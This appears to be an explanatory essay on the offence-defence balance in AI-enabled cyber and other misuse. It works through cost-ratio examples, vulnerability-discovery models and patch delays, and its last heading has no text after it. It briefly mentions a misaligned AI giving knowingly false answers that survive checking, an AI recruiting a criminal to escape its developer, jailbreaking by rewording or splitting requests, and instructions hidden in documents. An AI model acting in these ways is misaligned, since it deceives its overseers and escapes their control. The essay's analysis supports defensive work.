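# The offence-defence balance in AI-enabled misuse: finding where attackers lead and using models to strengthen defences there

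## Misuse, dual-use models and the idea of helping defenders first

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as when a criminal has a chatbot write fraudulent emails or a hacker has one look for a way into a company's network. Preventing misuse is hard largely because AI models are dual-use, meaning that the abilities that make them useful for protection also make them useful for harm. A model that can find weak points in a power company's software could help the company's engineers fix them or help an attacker turn the power off. Researchers therefore study the offence-defence balance, which is roughly how much money and effort a successful attack takes compared with preventing it. Where attacking takes less, some researchers propose giving defenders a head start by using AI models on the weak spots before attackers do, and by giving the people who guard those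 spots the best models before everyone else.

### Misuse, accidents and AI systems that act on their own

Not all harm from AI is misuse. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how the AI company Google DeepMind means to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, and they sort the risks mainly by who the adversary is. In misuse it is the user, for instance a hacker who gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. In what they call misalignment it is the AI system itself, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend; their example is a system that gives a confident answer, good enough to survive human checking, while knowing the answer to be false. A mistake has no adversary at all. An AI system running a power grid might overload a transmission line and burn it out because it had no information that the line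 needed maintenance. (They add a fourth group, structural risks, for harm that comes out of many people, companies and systems interacting, with no single one at fault.)

Distinguishing misuse from mistakes matters because the remedies differ. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to keep severe harm from mistakes much rarer than severe harm from misuse. That seems right, because a human attacker, unlike a power line, deliberately looks for the case engineers forgot to test.

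Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between types of risk are blurry. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it escape from its developer's computers. Their definition also counts harm as misuse only if it goes against the developer's intent. This would exclude a government that broke into a rival's networks with a model built for that purpose, even though the people defending those networks would face much the same problem. For thinking about defence, it works better to define misuse as a person deliberately using AI to cause harm.

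Before AI, societies got fairly good at stopping the worst misuse of technology, partly by making large-scale harm difficult and partly by punishing those who tried it. Shah and colleagues list several ways AI could upset this arrangement. It could give one user expert knowledge and the equivalent of a large workforce. It could help that user avoid detection, although investigators have AI too, and Shah and colleagues consider the balance unclear. It reduces an attacker's dependence on other people, who might refuse to help or tell someone. Laws, norms and monitoring also take time to adapt, while the models change quickly. In their account, how much any of this raises the danger depends on whether AI helps attackers substantially more than defenders.

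### One flaw, two uses

Suppose a thousand hospitals use the same program to store patient records, and its programmer forgot to make it check whether the person asking for a record has permission to see it. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Somebody reading the code then notices that the check is missing.

If the person who learns of the vulnerability works for the program's maker, the next step is a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. The patch protects a hospital only once the hospital installs it. A thief would instead develop an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability, in this case to copy the hospital's records. If the thief strikes before the maker has issued a patch, the flaw is called a zero-day because the maker has had no days to fix it.

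An employee looking for a flaw in code to fix it and a thief looking for the same flaw to exploit it do the same work until they find it. A model that read the code for them would give both the same answer, and it could not tell from the code which of them was asking. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which more than a hundred experts contributed, notes that attackers can use AI to discover vulnerabilities rapidly and defenders can use it to find and patch them first. It cites a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, along with some that nobody had planted. Newer models do considerably more. DARPA wanted tools for securing critical software, but attackers can use the same skill to find ways in.

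Attackers and defenders both start by finding a flaw in the software, but this does not make them evenly matched, because the work that follows is different. If a thousand hospitals use a program, its maker has to write a patch that breaks nothing else and then persuade them all to install it, while a thief needs only one hospital that has not yet done so. However, the maker can search the code before anyone outside has seen it, and a single patch fixes the flaw for every hospital that installs it. Which of these effects is larger depends on the details of the case, and those details are different in biology or fraud.

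### The limits of refusing

An obvious remedy is to train models to refuse harmful requests. Developers do this, especially for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They also filter inputs and outputs and monitor accounts for suspicious patterns. These measures, called safeguards, stop some attackers and slow others down, but Bengio and colleagues note that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces.

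A request often doesn't show what the user intends. Attackers and defenders can both ask a model to "find the flaws in this code", so a developer who blocks such requests also blocks a hospital's own security staff. Bengio and colleagues say governments face this dilemma too, since broad restrictions on offensive uses can slow the spread of defensive tools. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers look at the user rather than the request, much as banks must verify their customers' identities, and open the riskier abilities only to users who have passed a review. Some developers already limit certain products to vetted organisations.

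All of this assumes that the developer controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves) and run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot recall it or monitor how people use it, and users can remove its safeguards much more easily. Open-weight models have benefits, especially for researchers and companies without much money. But once an open-weight model can do what a restricted frontier model does, attackers no longer need to get past the restrictions. Safeguards on the best models therefore give only temporary protection, and someone has to decide how to use that time.

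### Where the defence-first idea comes from

In the early 2000s, when the worry was tiny self-replicating machines and engineered disease more than AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development". This means speeding up protective technologies, such as vaccines, drugs and sensors, and delaying dangerous ones for as long as possible. Bostrom reasoned that a ban on a commercially valuable technology will fail somewhere, at least if many countries can build it without rare materials or large factories, and that with some technologies a single failure could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. On this view, a dual-use advance that helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security, unless responsible countries make it, in which case their lead over potential enemies has some value. The present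 case for giving defenders early access to AI models looks a lot like that exception, with companies and hospitals in the place of countries.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, brought the idea to a wider public in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The essay was partly a reply to "effective accelerationism", a movement that wants all technological progress to go faster. Buterin shared much of the movement's enthusiasm but thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed, and proposed "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. As well as making a case based on safety, Buterin argues that free and open societies do better where defence is easy, and gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive with very little central power.

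Buterin divides defence into physical defence (such as sturdy infrastructure), biological defence, and two kinds that concern information. "Cyber defence" covers cases where reasonable people readily agree on who the attacker is, such as the theft of a digital wallet, and "info defence" covers cases where they do not, such as a dispute over what counts as misinformation. The distinction is useful because it is hard to favour the defender before settling who that is. Buterin concedes that many technologies are hard to classify, and gives the example of nuclear weapons, which favour offence, alongside nuclear power, which favours neither side.

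This version of the idea is in tension with early access for selected defenders. Buterin distrusts plans that give a small group a great deal of power and rely on it to act well. His essay describes informal polls that asked whether people would prefer a monopoly on a technology too dangerous for general use or a ten-year delay. Large majorities chose the delay across three platforms and three candidates for the monopolist. An early-access programme is a mild and temporary monopoly, so its supporters need to explain why the holders deserve trust and when the monopoly ends.

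*d/acc* (2025), a follow-up essay, sets out the objection that Buterin found most compelling, which came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that the world could build all the vaccines, air filters and secure software it wanted if it had fifty years, but that AI as capable as people may be three years away, and AI far beyond them another three. In that case, speeding up good technologies is not enough, and someone must also slow down the bad ones. Buterin largely accepts this as a reason to consider regulation, and would start with legal liability for harm. Liability might extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI system takes over, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. For an emergency, Buterin would want the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. On this view, a defence-first policy also needs measures that slow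 harmful technologies, to allow time to build the defences.

Bostrom and Buterin were writing about technology in general. Shah and colleagues apply the idea to AI models in particular, under the heading of "societal readiness", and propose using the abilities that create the danger to strengthen society's defences against it. The aim is that causing severe harm should go on requiring a lot of skill and resources even when the attacker has AI. Their examples come from three areas:

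- In biology, they suggest detecting pandemics early, by analysing public data or by sequencing genetic material in wastewater and looking for fragments that are multiplying. They also suggest a system through which people could report infections nearby without giving up their privacy.
- In cyber defence, they would work with power utilities and similar companies to patch vulnerabilities, develop software that is harder to break into, and improve the systems that watch networks for unusual activity, which raise too many false alarms.
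- Against manipulation, they mention tools against scams, such as SynthID, which marks AI-generated content so that others can recognise it, and something like Community Notes (short corrections that users attach to social media posts) for the whole internet.

Two of the examples, Community Notes and EPIWATCH, a service that looks for outbreaks in public data, already appeared in Buterin's 2023 essay. The proposal takes up about a page of a very long paper. Most of the paper's strategy against misuse consists of keeping dangerous abilities away from the wrong people, and the proposal is a backstop for when that fails. Shah and colleagues do not rank the examples, estimate what they would cost or say which ones could be ready before attackers catch up.

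### Which side does AI help more?

Nobody knows in general whether AI will benefit attackers or defenders more. Bengio and colleagues write that for cyberattacks this "remains uncertain". One reason is that, although criminals and state-backed groups certainly use AI, a rise in recorded attacks may be due to AI, better detection or something unrelated, and incident reports seldom show which. Bengio and colleagues also drew only on evidence published before December 2025.

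They treat the balance as something people can shift by deciding who gets access to models, which research to fund and what standards AI tools must meet. Defenders are currently at a disadvantage because there is no standard way to show that an AI security tool is reliable. A hospital or a power company cannot easily adopt one until someone can vouch for it, while attackers can use a tool that fails half the time because they can keep trying.

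Funding is also a problem. The benefits of a more resilient society spread widely, so no single company has much reason to pay for them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has awarded grants of at most £4 million in total for projects that safeguard societal systems. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a range of causes, including technical work on resilience. By comparison, private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a defensive tool may itself make new kinds of harm possible.

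It makes more sense to ask where attackers lead, and how models can strengthen the defences there, than to seek a single verdict for all of AI. Such a verdict would probably be of little use even if someone could reach one. A hospital's software, a city's protection against disease and a pensioner's ability to recognise a fake phone call have different attackers, defenders and costs, and there is no reason why AI should favour the same side in all three. The answers also bear on who should get a new model first when it could help both sides, which developers have begun to settle in practice with programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

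## What the offence-defence balance measures

The idea of an offence-defence balance comes from the study of war. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis used it to explain why countries that only want to be left alone still end up in arms races. If one country strengthens its army for protection, its neighbours can't be sure that protection is the purpose, so they strengthen theirs, and everyone may end up less safe. Jervis thought this "security dilemma" was much worse when countries couldn't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and when taking territory was easier than holding it. Where holding it is easier, a country can make itself a lot safer while making its neighbours only slightly less safe.

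Jervis split the second of these conditions into two questions. One is whether a country has to spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar a rival spends on attacking forces. The other is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. Governments can get the answers badly wrong. Bismarck's wars in the nineteenth century were quick and fairly cheap, so many leaders expected the next big European war to be the same.

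In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the offence-defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If it takes $3 of attacking forces to overcome $1 of defending forces, the balance is 3:1 and favours defence. If it takes 50 cents, the balance is 1:2 and favours offence. They assumed that both sides spend their money sensibly, so that the ratio reflects the situation rather than either side's mistakes.

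In misuse, the attacker usually wants something other than territory, such as money, stolen records or a power cut, and most of the cost on both sides is skilled labour. The definition carries over easily, though: the ratio is the cost of a successful attack to the cost of preventing it, and it has a value only for a given attacker, defender and goal. A kind of misuse in which attacking costs less is an attacker-favoured domain, or "offence-dominant" in much of the literature. (Some economists prefer to compare what one more unit of investment achieves on each side. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) does this for AI in computer security, and there a ratio below one favours the defender, so it pays to check which way up a ratio is.)

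### A clinic and a bank

Suppose a criminal gang steals records and demands money not to publish them. Each attempt costs the gang $10,000 in tools, stolen passwords and labour, regardless of the target, and one victim in five pays. These numbers are invented, but the payment rate is close to a real one. Coveware, a company that handles extortion cases, reported in its quarterly review *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) that nearly 80% of incidents in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment.

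Hardly any defence stops every attempt, so "preventing" the attack here means making it unprofitable. A clinic that pays hands over $250,000, but not every clinic pays, so a theft earns the gang $50,000 on average. At $10,000 an attempt, the gang loses money once fewer than one attempt in five succeeds. The clinic has no security staff, so it would have to pay an outside firm $150,000 a year to get below that rate. At one success in five attempts, each theft costs the gang $50,000, so the balance is $50,000 to $150,000, or 1:3.

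A bank that pays the gang gives it $5 million, so a theft earns $1 million on average. The bank therefore has to meet a much stricter standard, holding the gang to less than one success in a hundred attempts. But it already has people watching its network day and night, and it can meet the standard by hiring two more analysts for $250,000 a year. The balance is 4:1.

| | Clinic | Bank |
|---|---|---|
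| Average earnings from one theft | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Success rate below which the attack loses money | 1 in 5 | 1 in 100 |
| Yearly cost to the defender of getting below it | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Balance (attack : defence) | 1:3 | 4:1 |

Whether data theft favours attackers depends partly on the target. The same gang with the same tools has the advantage over the clinic but not the bank.

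The balance depends on the attacker's goal as well as the target. If the gang locked the clinic's files instead of copying them, the clinic might need only $20,000 of backups to make the attack pointless, and the balance would be 5:2. Attackers can choose the goal that suits them. The Silent Ransom Group, for example, whose internal chats leaked in 2026, had largely given up locking files, which takes a lot of labour, and moved to theft and trickery.

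The balance also depends on skill. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that attackers' apparent built-in advantage comes mostly from their simpler goals and from poor management by defenders. If the clinic's staff installed updates promptly and checked who had access to what, the clinic might need to buy only $50,000 of outside help, which would bring the balance to 1:1 without new technology.

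The balance also depends on which costs are counted. The example counts only the two new analysts, because the bank's existing security team also stops many other attackers. If a fair share of the team's cost brought the total to $2 million, the bank's balance would be 1:2 and the gang would appear to be ahead. Some of the cost also falls on other organisations, such as the companies that write and patch the bank's software. Real estimates vary widely, partly for these reasons. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) mentions published cost estimates for offensive operations that differ by a factor of a million.

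Even within computer security, the ratio between the costs of attack and defence can be very lopsided in either direction. An attacker can submit a fake bug fix containing a new vulnerability to a software project, hoping that an overworked volunteer will accept it. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research that puts the cost of this attack at about a thousandth of the cost of defending against it, with automated defences catching only around 62% of cases. In the other direction, Slayton attributes Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment machinery, to the United States and Israel, and estimates that it probably cost them far more than it cost Iran, while delaying the nuclear programme by less than three months. The spying was the expensive part, because the attackers had to know how Iran's engineers ran the machines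 in order to break them unnoticed, and most of that knowledge was not on any computer.

### Uplift, success rates, frequency and harm

People often mistake other measures for the offence-defence balance, and the most tempting one in discussions of AI is uplift. Uplift is how much better a person performs a harmful task with an AI model than with the other tools available, so it measures only the attacker's side.

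Suppose a new model cuts the gang's cost per attempt from $10,000 to $2,000. To keep thefts unprofitable, the clinic must now hold the gang below one success in 25 attempts instead of one in five. Doing that by its old methods might cost the clinic perhaps $400,000 a year, which would move the balance from 1:3 to 1:8. But if the same model can also monitor the clinic's network well enough to meet the new standard for $25,000 a year, the balance becomes 2:1 once the clinic has installed it. Until then, the balance is 1:8. After installation, the clinic is better placed than before the model existed, despite the gang's fivefold uplift. A study that measures only how much a model helps attackers can therefore reveal a danger, but it can't show which way the balance has moved.

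The share of attacks that succeed is also a poor guide, because failed attempts can cost very little. If each attempt costs $10 and one in a thousand works, each success costs the attacker $10,000 on average. If preventing that success costs the victim $20,000, the attacker has the advantage despite failing 99.9% of the time. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes this point about AI agents: "What matters is not flawless performance but the change in cost and scale." Agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, including obscure systems that used to be too much trouble to attack.

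Success rates also depend heavily on what counts as success. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches between two teams of AI agents. Each team had 15 minutes to protect a vulnerable machine while attacking the other team's identical one. The defending agents patched at least one vulnerability 54.3% of the time, and the attacking agents broke in 28.3% of the time. But some defenders broke the service they were protecting. The defenders' rate fell to 23.9% when success also required keeping everything running, and to 15.2% when it required keeping every intruder out as well. Neither of these stricter rates differed significantly from the attackers' rate.

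A hospital would want the strictest of those standards, so the headline result overstates how well the defenders did. The defenders also started with full control of their machines, while the attackers had only a network address. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which is far behind current models. The experiment is a good argument for setting the goal before measuring anything, but it is weak evidence about which side AI favours now.

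How often attacks happen is also a separate matter. Coker (2026), in *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*, reports a record 2,627 claimed attacks in the third quarter of 2026. Coveware found that payment rates that quarter were close to their historic lows. Similarly, The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* cites figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, showing that claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025 while the share of victims who paid fell to a record low of 28%.

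These numbers don't show that attackers were winning more easily, because a gang that gets paid less often may try more often. But the average price of ready-made access to a victim's network, one of the gangs' costs, fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. Attack frequency also depends on the attacker's motivation. Slayton points out that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at far more than Stuxnet cost them, so the attack went ahead even though it was expensive relative to the defence.

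Finally, the balance doesn't measure total harm. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in ransom payments in 2025, while the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover alone did more than $2.5 billion of economic damage. O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, makes a similar point about war, in reply to an argument that the balance must be stable because the rate of deaths in war has shown no long-run trend since 1400. O'Keefe answers that the balance is specific to a pair of opponents, and that deaths can rise or fall when it shifts. Easy conquest should mean more wars, but strong defences can mean longer ones, as in the First World War. The destructiveness of weapons is also separate from the balance.

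*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because keeping the peace then requires little arming. They do worst when the balance is somewhere in the middle, not when offence is strongest. This is in tension with the view of Bengio and colleagues that harms become less likely and less severe as the balance shifts towards defence. Their view is a reasonable expectation for most crime, but it doesn't follow from the balance alone.

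### The objection that there is no single balance

A 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct, also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same cost ratio but argues that there is no single offence-defence balance. In its example of three imaginary countries, Countryland would have to spend three times as much to seize half of mountainous Nationplace as Nationplace would have to spend to stop it, a balance of 3:1. The balance for seizing all of Nationplace would be 1:1, because Nationplace has too few people to guard everything. For attacking exposed Stateground instead, it would be 1:2. As with the clinic and the bank, the balance depends on what the attacker is trying to take.

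But Nationplace could also attack Countryland, which is flat and open, and for that attack the balance is 1:6. The pair therefore has two balances, one for each direction, and a country that improves its defence may not improve its ability to attack. The essay multiplies the two ratios, gets 1:2, and concludes that both countries have reason to prefer attacking. That conclusion needs an extra assumption, because ratios don't show how many dollars are at stake. If Nationplace's attack were very cheap, Countryland could spend six times as much on blocking it and still pay less than it would to invade Nationplace.

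Countryland then builds enormous walls, which improve its balance against Nationplace from 1:6 to 1:1. But Stateground has a secret stock of contagious biological weapons, and has held back only for fear that the disease would spread across the border to its own people. The walls would now stop that spread, so by protecting itself against Nationplace, Countryland has made an attack much less risky for Stateground.

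Crime has a milder version of this problem. If banks become harder to rob, gangs may turn to clinics. Coveware saw signs of a divided market in late 2026, with large companies refusing multimillion-dollar demands while gangs pressed mid-sized ones for more. A shift from banks to clinics would mean more attacks on clinics, but it need not change any clinic's ratio. The ratio would get worse if, for example, banks hired so many security analysts that clinics could no longer afford one.

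A good reply to the objection's point about two balances is that in most misuse only one side attacks. A clinic won't extort money from the gang that is extorting it, and a city won't release a disease to stop a lone terrorist. Because the roles are fixed, each goal has one ratio, and better defences don't frighten anyone into arming. The Course Correct accepts this for lone-wolf bioterrorism. Its warning about side effects still stands, and a ratio worked out for one attacker and target may still be wrong for another.

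The reply fails for rival states. Either can attack, and each may fear that the other will go first, so Jervis's question about timing matters again. Slayton notes that a government that finds foreign spies in its networks can't easily tell whether they are gathering information for defence or preparing an attack, because the difference is intent. A rival would have the same trouble judging a powerful AI model that a government says it acquired to protect its power grid.

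Even in crime, the roles of attacker and defender are not entirely fixed. Lohn observes that states protect or direct some criminal groups. The police also go on the attack, as in Operation Endgame, a campaign by Europol, the FBI and others against the people who make and run criminal software. Chainalysis thinks police action has broken big gangs into smaller ones, many with software so poor that victims can undo the damage. The clinic benefits from such operations even though it can't carry them out itself.

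Lohn also doubts that a single balance is feasible or even desirable, partly because people have used the term for so many things, including how tempted rivals are to attack, how much each side spends, how much damage results, and how much influence a small country gains by threatening a large one. It can even refer to inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. Lohn advises asking how technology and policy can push the balance further towards defence, whichever side it favours now. This is the right advice for the clinic, because although moving from 1:3 to 1:2 would leave the gang with the advantage, it would cut the cost of protection from $150,000 a year to $100,000, which more clinics could afford.

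Someone with a limited budget still has to decide where to strengthen defences first. That requires at least a rough idea of where attackers lead and how the balance would change as both sides invested more. A rough estimate may be enough. In the example, the clinic would still be the weaker spot if both ratios were wrong by a factor of three.

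## How the balance moves when both sides improve

The balance between attacker and defender can shift even when both increase their spending in the same proportion. If a criminal gang must spend $3 million to overcome a clinic's $1 million of defence, it would not necessarily need $6 million to overcome $2 million. Stating the balance as a single number misses this. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) showed the effect in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* In their models of ground invasions and software flaws, extra spending on both sides helps the attacker while spending is low and helps the defender once it is high. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

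The pattern matters for AI because a tool that makes software flaws cheaper to find works much like a bigger budget. If everyone gets the tool, attackers' and defenders' budgets in effect grow at the same time.

### Contest success functions

Garfinkel and Dafoe use a contest success function, E[S] = F(A, D), which gives the attacker's expected success for any level of investment by each side. A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S is a measure of success, such as the territory taken or the number of flaws the attacker can use. The function gives the average value of S, written E[S], because the same investments can lead to different results.

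This function can be used to measure the balance in two ways. One is to fix a level of success and work out how much the attacker must invest to reach it against a given defence, which gives the cost ratio used so far. (Garfinkel and Dafoe put the defender's figure on top, so a larger number in their paper means an easier attack.) The other is to fix the ratio, for instance by having both sides invest equally, and see how the attacker's success changes as both investments grow.

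### Invading a country

A wall along half a border is nearly useless because an invader can walk round it, so extending it along the whole border far more than doubles its value. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany avoided in 1940 by coming through Belgium. The French had not extended the line partly because of the cost, so the defence might have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

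In their invasion model, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly along the border, while the attacker masses its troops at a few points. Only a limited number of troops can be useful at one point, and that number is the model's unit of troops. Defenders fight from cover, so the attacker must outnumber them at a point to break through.

Suppose a defender spreads its troops evenly across ten points, and an attacker can send at most one unit of troops to each point and loses two soldiers for every defender it meets. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends its whole force to one point, meets a tenth of a unit there, and gets 0.8 units through. With two units each, the attacker gets a total of 1.2 units through at two points. With four units each, the total falls back to 0.8, and with five it is zero, because the half unit defending each point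 is enough to stop the one unit the attacker can send there. Equal growth therefore helps the attacker at first, while the points are thinly held, but eventually leaves every point too well defended to get through.

### Ten flaws in a program

The same thing happens with software. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's second model, a program has N vulnerabilities, and each unit of effort finds one on average. The attacker gains a zero-day whenever it finds a vulnerability that the defender has missed. If the attacker spends A units of effort and the defender spends D, and neither has found everything, the expected number of zero-days is A × (N − D)/N, the number of vulnerabilities the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed.

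With ten flaws, if the defender invests one unit, the attacker must invest about 1.1 units for each expected zero-day, so the balance of attack to defence is 10:9. If the defender invests five units, the attacker needs only two, and the balance shifts towards offence, to 2:5. If the defender invests nine, the attacker needs ten, and the balance returns to 10:9. If the defender invests more than nine, the attacker's expected number of zero-days stays below one, however much they invest.

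A small change to the model gives the chance that the attacker gets in at all. Let the attacker find each flaw with probability a, and let the defender find and fix each one with probability d, independently. For any one flaw, the chance that the attacker has it and the defender has not fixed it is a(1 − d). The chance that the attacker holds at least one unfixed flaw out of N is then 1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^N. The results for ten flaws and equally capable sides are:

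| Share of flaws each side finds | Expected unfixed flaws in the attacker's hands | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9% |

When each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker finds about one, and the defender has almost certainly missed it. At 50%, the attacker finds five, and the defender has missed about half of them. At 90%, the attacker finds nine, but the defender has fixed nearly all of them. Finding more flaws always helps the attacker, but once both sides find more than half, each further improvement by both leaves the attacker with fewer unfixed flaws to exploit.

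### When new flaws keep arriving

The example assumes a fixed set of ten flaws, but real programs keep changing. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) points out that new features, suppliers' updates and even security fixes can introduce new flaws. Suppose the program gains ten new flaws a year and both sides find 99% of them. The attacker's chance of finding at least one that the defender missed is 9% in any one year but 63% over ten years. New code therefore helps the attacker, and the defender has to keep finding nearly every flaw instead of doing so once.

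*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves a similar result for attacks on AI systems themselves, such as instructions hidden in a document that an AI assistant reads. If there are finitely many possible attacks, testing always has some chance of finding each one, and repairs work and last, the defender will eventually block them all. With 1,000 possible attacks and a 5% chance of finding each in any round of testing, about 230 rounds are enough to be 99% sure of finding them all. If the number of possible attacks keeps growing, the defender can still eventually block any particular attack, but another may always be open.

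The speed at which flaws arrive matters too. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws as a queue that grows as new ones appear and shrinks as they are patched or exploited. In one example, flaw arrivals, attacks and patching all become four times as fast. The average backlog stays the same, but successful exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time because there are four times as many flaws. Attackers exploit about 41% of new flaws in both cases, so the example is more a warning about AI that writes insecure code quickly than about AI that attacks quickly. When only the defender goes without AI, exploits rise to 13.23, about 66% of new flaws.

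Even if no new code is added, software may contain too many flaws to find them all. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models the rate of discovery as falling with time t in proportion to t^−α. The total number of flaws found levels off if α is above 1 and keeps growing if it is below 1. For simple automated testing, α was between 2 and 4, so the tools soon ran out of flaws they could find. For people paid by companies to report flaws, α was around 0.4. A real program can't contain infinitely many flaws, but these people showed no sign of running out.

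A stronger AI model may find many flaws that an earlier one missed. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that an earlier Claude model found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser, while Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners before any wider release, helped find 271. The two searches may have differed in effort, and the severity of the 271 is not public. Still, a defender who had fixed every flaw the earlier model could find would have had many more left to fix than it seemed. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, is more hopeful. It argues that severe flaws tend to be superficial and that Mythos Preview found many of the easy ones. If that is right, defenders could fix most of the dangerous flaws fairly soon.

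### Unequal effort and overlapping discoveries

Nothing guarantees that a and d rise together. If the attacker reaches 50% while the defender stays at 10%, perhaps because it never invested, the attacker's chance of holding an unfixed flaw is 99.7% instead of 94%. If the defender reaches 90% while the attacker is at 50%, the chance is 40%, which is roughly why a head start for defenders might help.

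The attacker's effort matters less as the defender nears full coverage. When the defender fixes 99% of flaws, an attacker who finds every flaw does little better than one who finds 99%. The number of attackers also matters less. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone who wants a program fixed as a single defender but consider one attacker at a time. In reality, many gangs search the same software, and together they might find nearly every flaw. If the defender fixes half the flaws, this would raise the chance that at least one gang holds an unfixed flaw from 94% to 99.9%. The extra gangs would barely raise that chance if the defender fixed 99%.

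Improving both sides by the same factor may not keep them level. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, model a flaw that draws more attackers the longer it stays open. The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the attackers' growth rate is below both the rate at which the defender discovers flaws and the defender's spare capacity to patch them. Otherwise, a few flaws that stay open unusually long attract so many attacks that the average is infinite. In one of their examples, AI speeds up attack and defence equally and patching keeps pace, but discovery does not, so the average becomes infinite. Endless growth in the number of attackers is a strong assumption, though, and in their other model, where attackers gradually lose interest, the average stays finite. The results suggest that a defender who improves only discovery or only patching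 can still fall behind.

Overlap between the two sides' discoveries helps the defender. If each side independently finds 50% of the flaws, the defender will have fixed half of what the attacker finds. If both sides tend to notice the same flaws, so that the defender has fixed 80% of what the attacker finds, the attacker's chance of finding an unfixed flaw falls from 94% to 65%. If they find exactly the same flaws, it falls to zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may overlap more than people do, which could offset some of the attacker's early gains. That seems plausible when both sides use the same AI model. However, an attacker who knows which code defenders check could search elsewhere, making the overlap smaller than it would be by chance.

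### When repair takes time

The least realistic assumption is that a flaw disappears as soon as the defender finds it. Suppose both sides find 99% of the flaws, but a hospital has installed only half of the patches. Its effective d is then about 50%, and the attacker has a 99.9% chance of knowing a flaw that works there. The hospital is worse off than when both sides found only half the flaws and defenders patched them instantly.

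*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this race in weekly rounds. An attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit. A defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. They give both sides the same AI model and upgrade it in steps from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. The frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, but the defender's overall losses barely change.

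Landolt and colleagues attribute this to the defender's longer list of steps, but the numbers they feed into the model suggest it also happens because exploit-writing improves more than patch-writing. With GPT-4o, those numbers imply that an attacker needs about 39 weeks on average to produce an exploit and a defender about 35 to ship a patch. With Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about 7 and the defender about 10. These numbers are uncertain because they come from five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, who estimated each model's skills from test results. The nine-week wait, which comes from industry data, depends least on those estimates, and a better model doesn't shorten it by itself.

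Lohn and Jackson reached a similar conclusion from older data on real patches. For flaws that become public before a patch exists, they estimated that the share of systems open to attack peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year. Most of the delay in fixing systems comes from installing patches, not writing them. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a summary from CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where they worked, reports that if perfect AI let both sides write exploits and patches instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed after 100 days than now. Installing patches five times faster would lower the peak by about a quarter.

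A patch can speed up an attack, since comparing the old and new versions of a program often reveals the flaw. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* warns that a boom in discovery could therefore itself become a danger if hospitals and utilities can't keep up with the updates. Discovery has already surged, and repairs are behind. Resilient Cyber's *Newsletter 93* reported in April 2026 that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. Some backlog is inevitable so soon after a search, and an unpatched flaw that nobody else knows about does no harm yet. But slow repair favours the attacker, and it can keep d low even when discovery is nearly perfect.

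### Where the pattern need not hold

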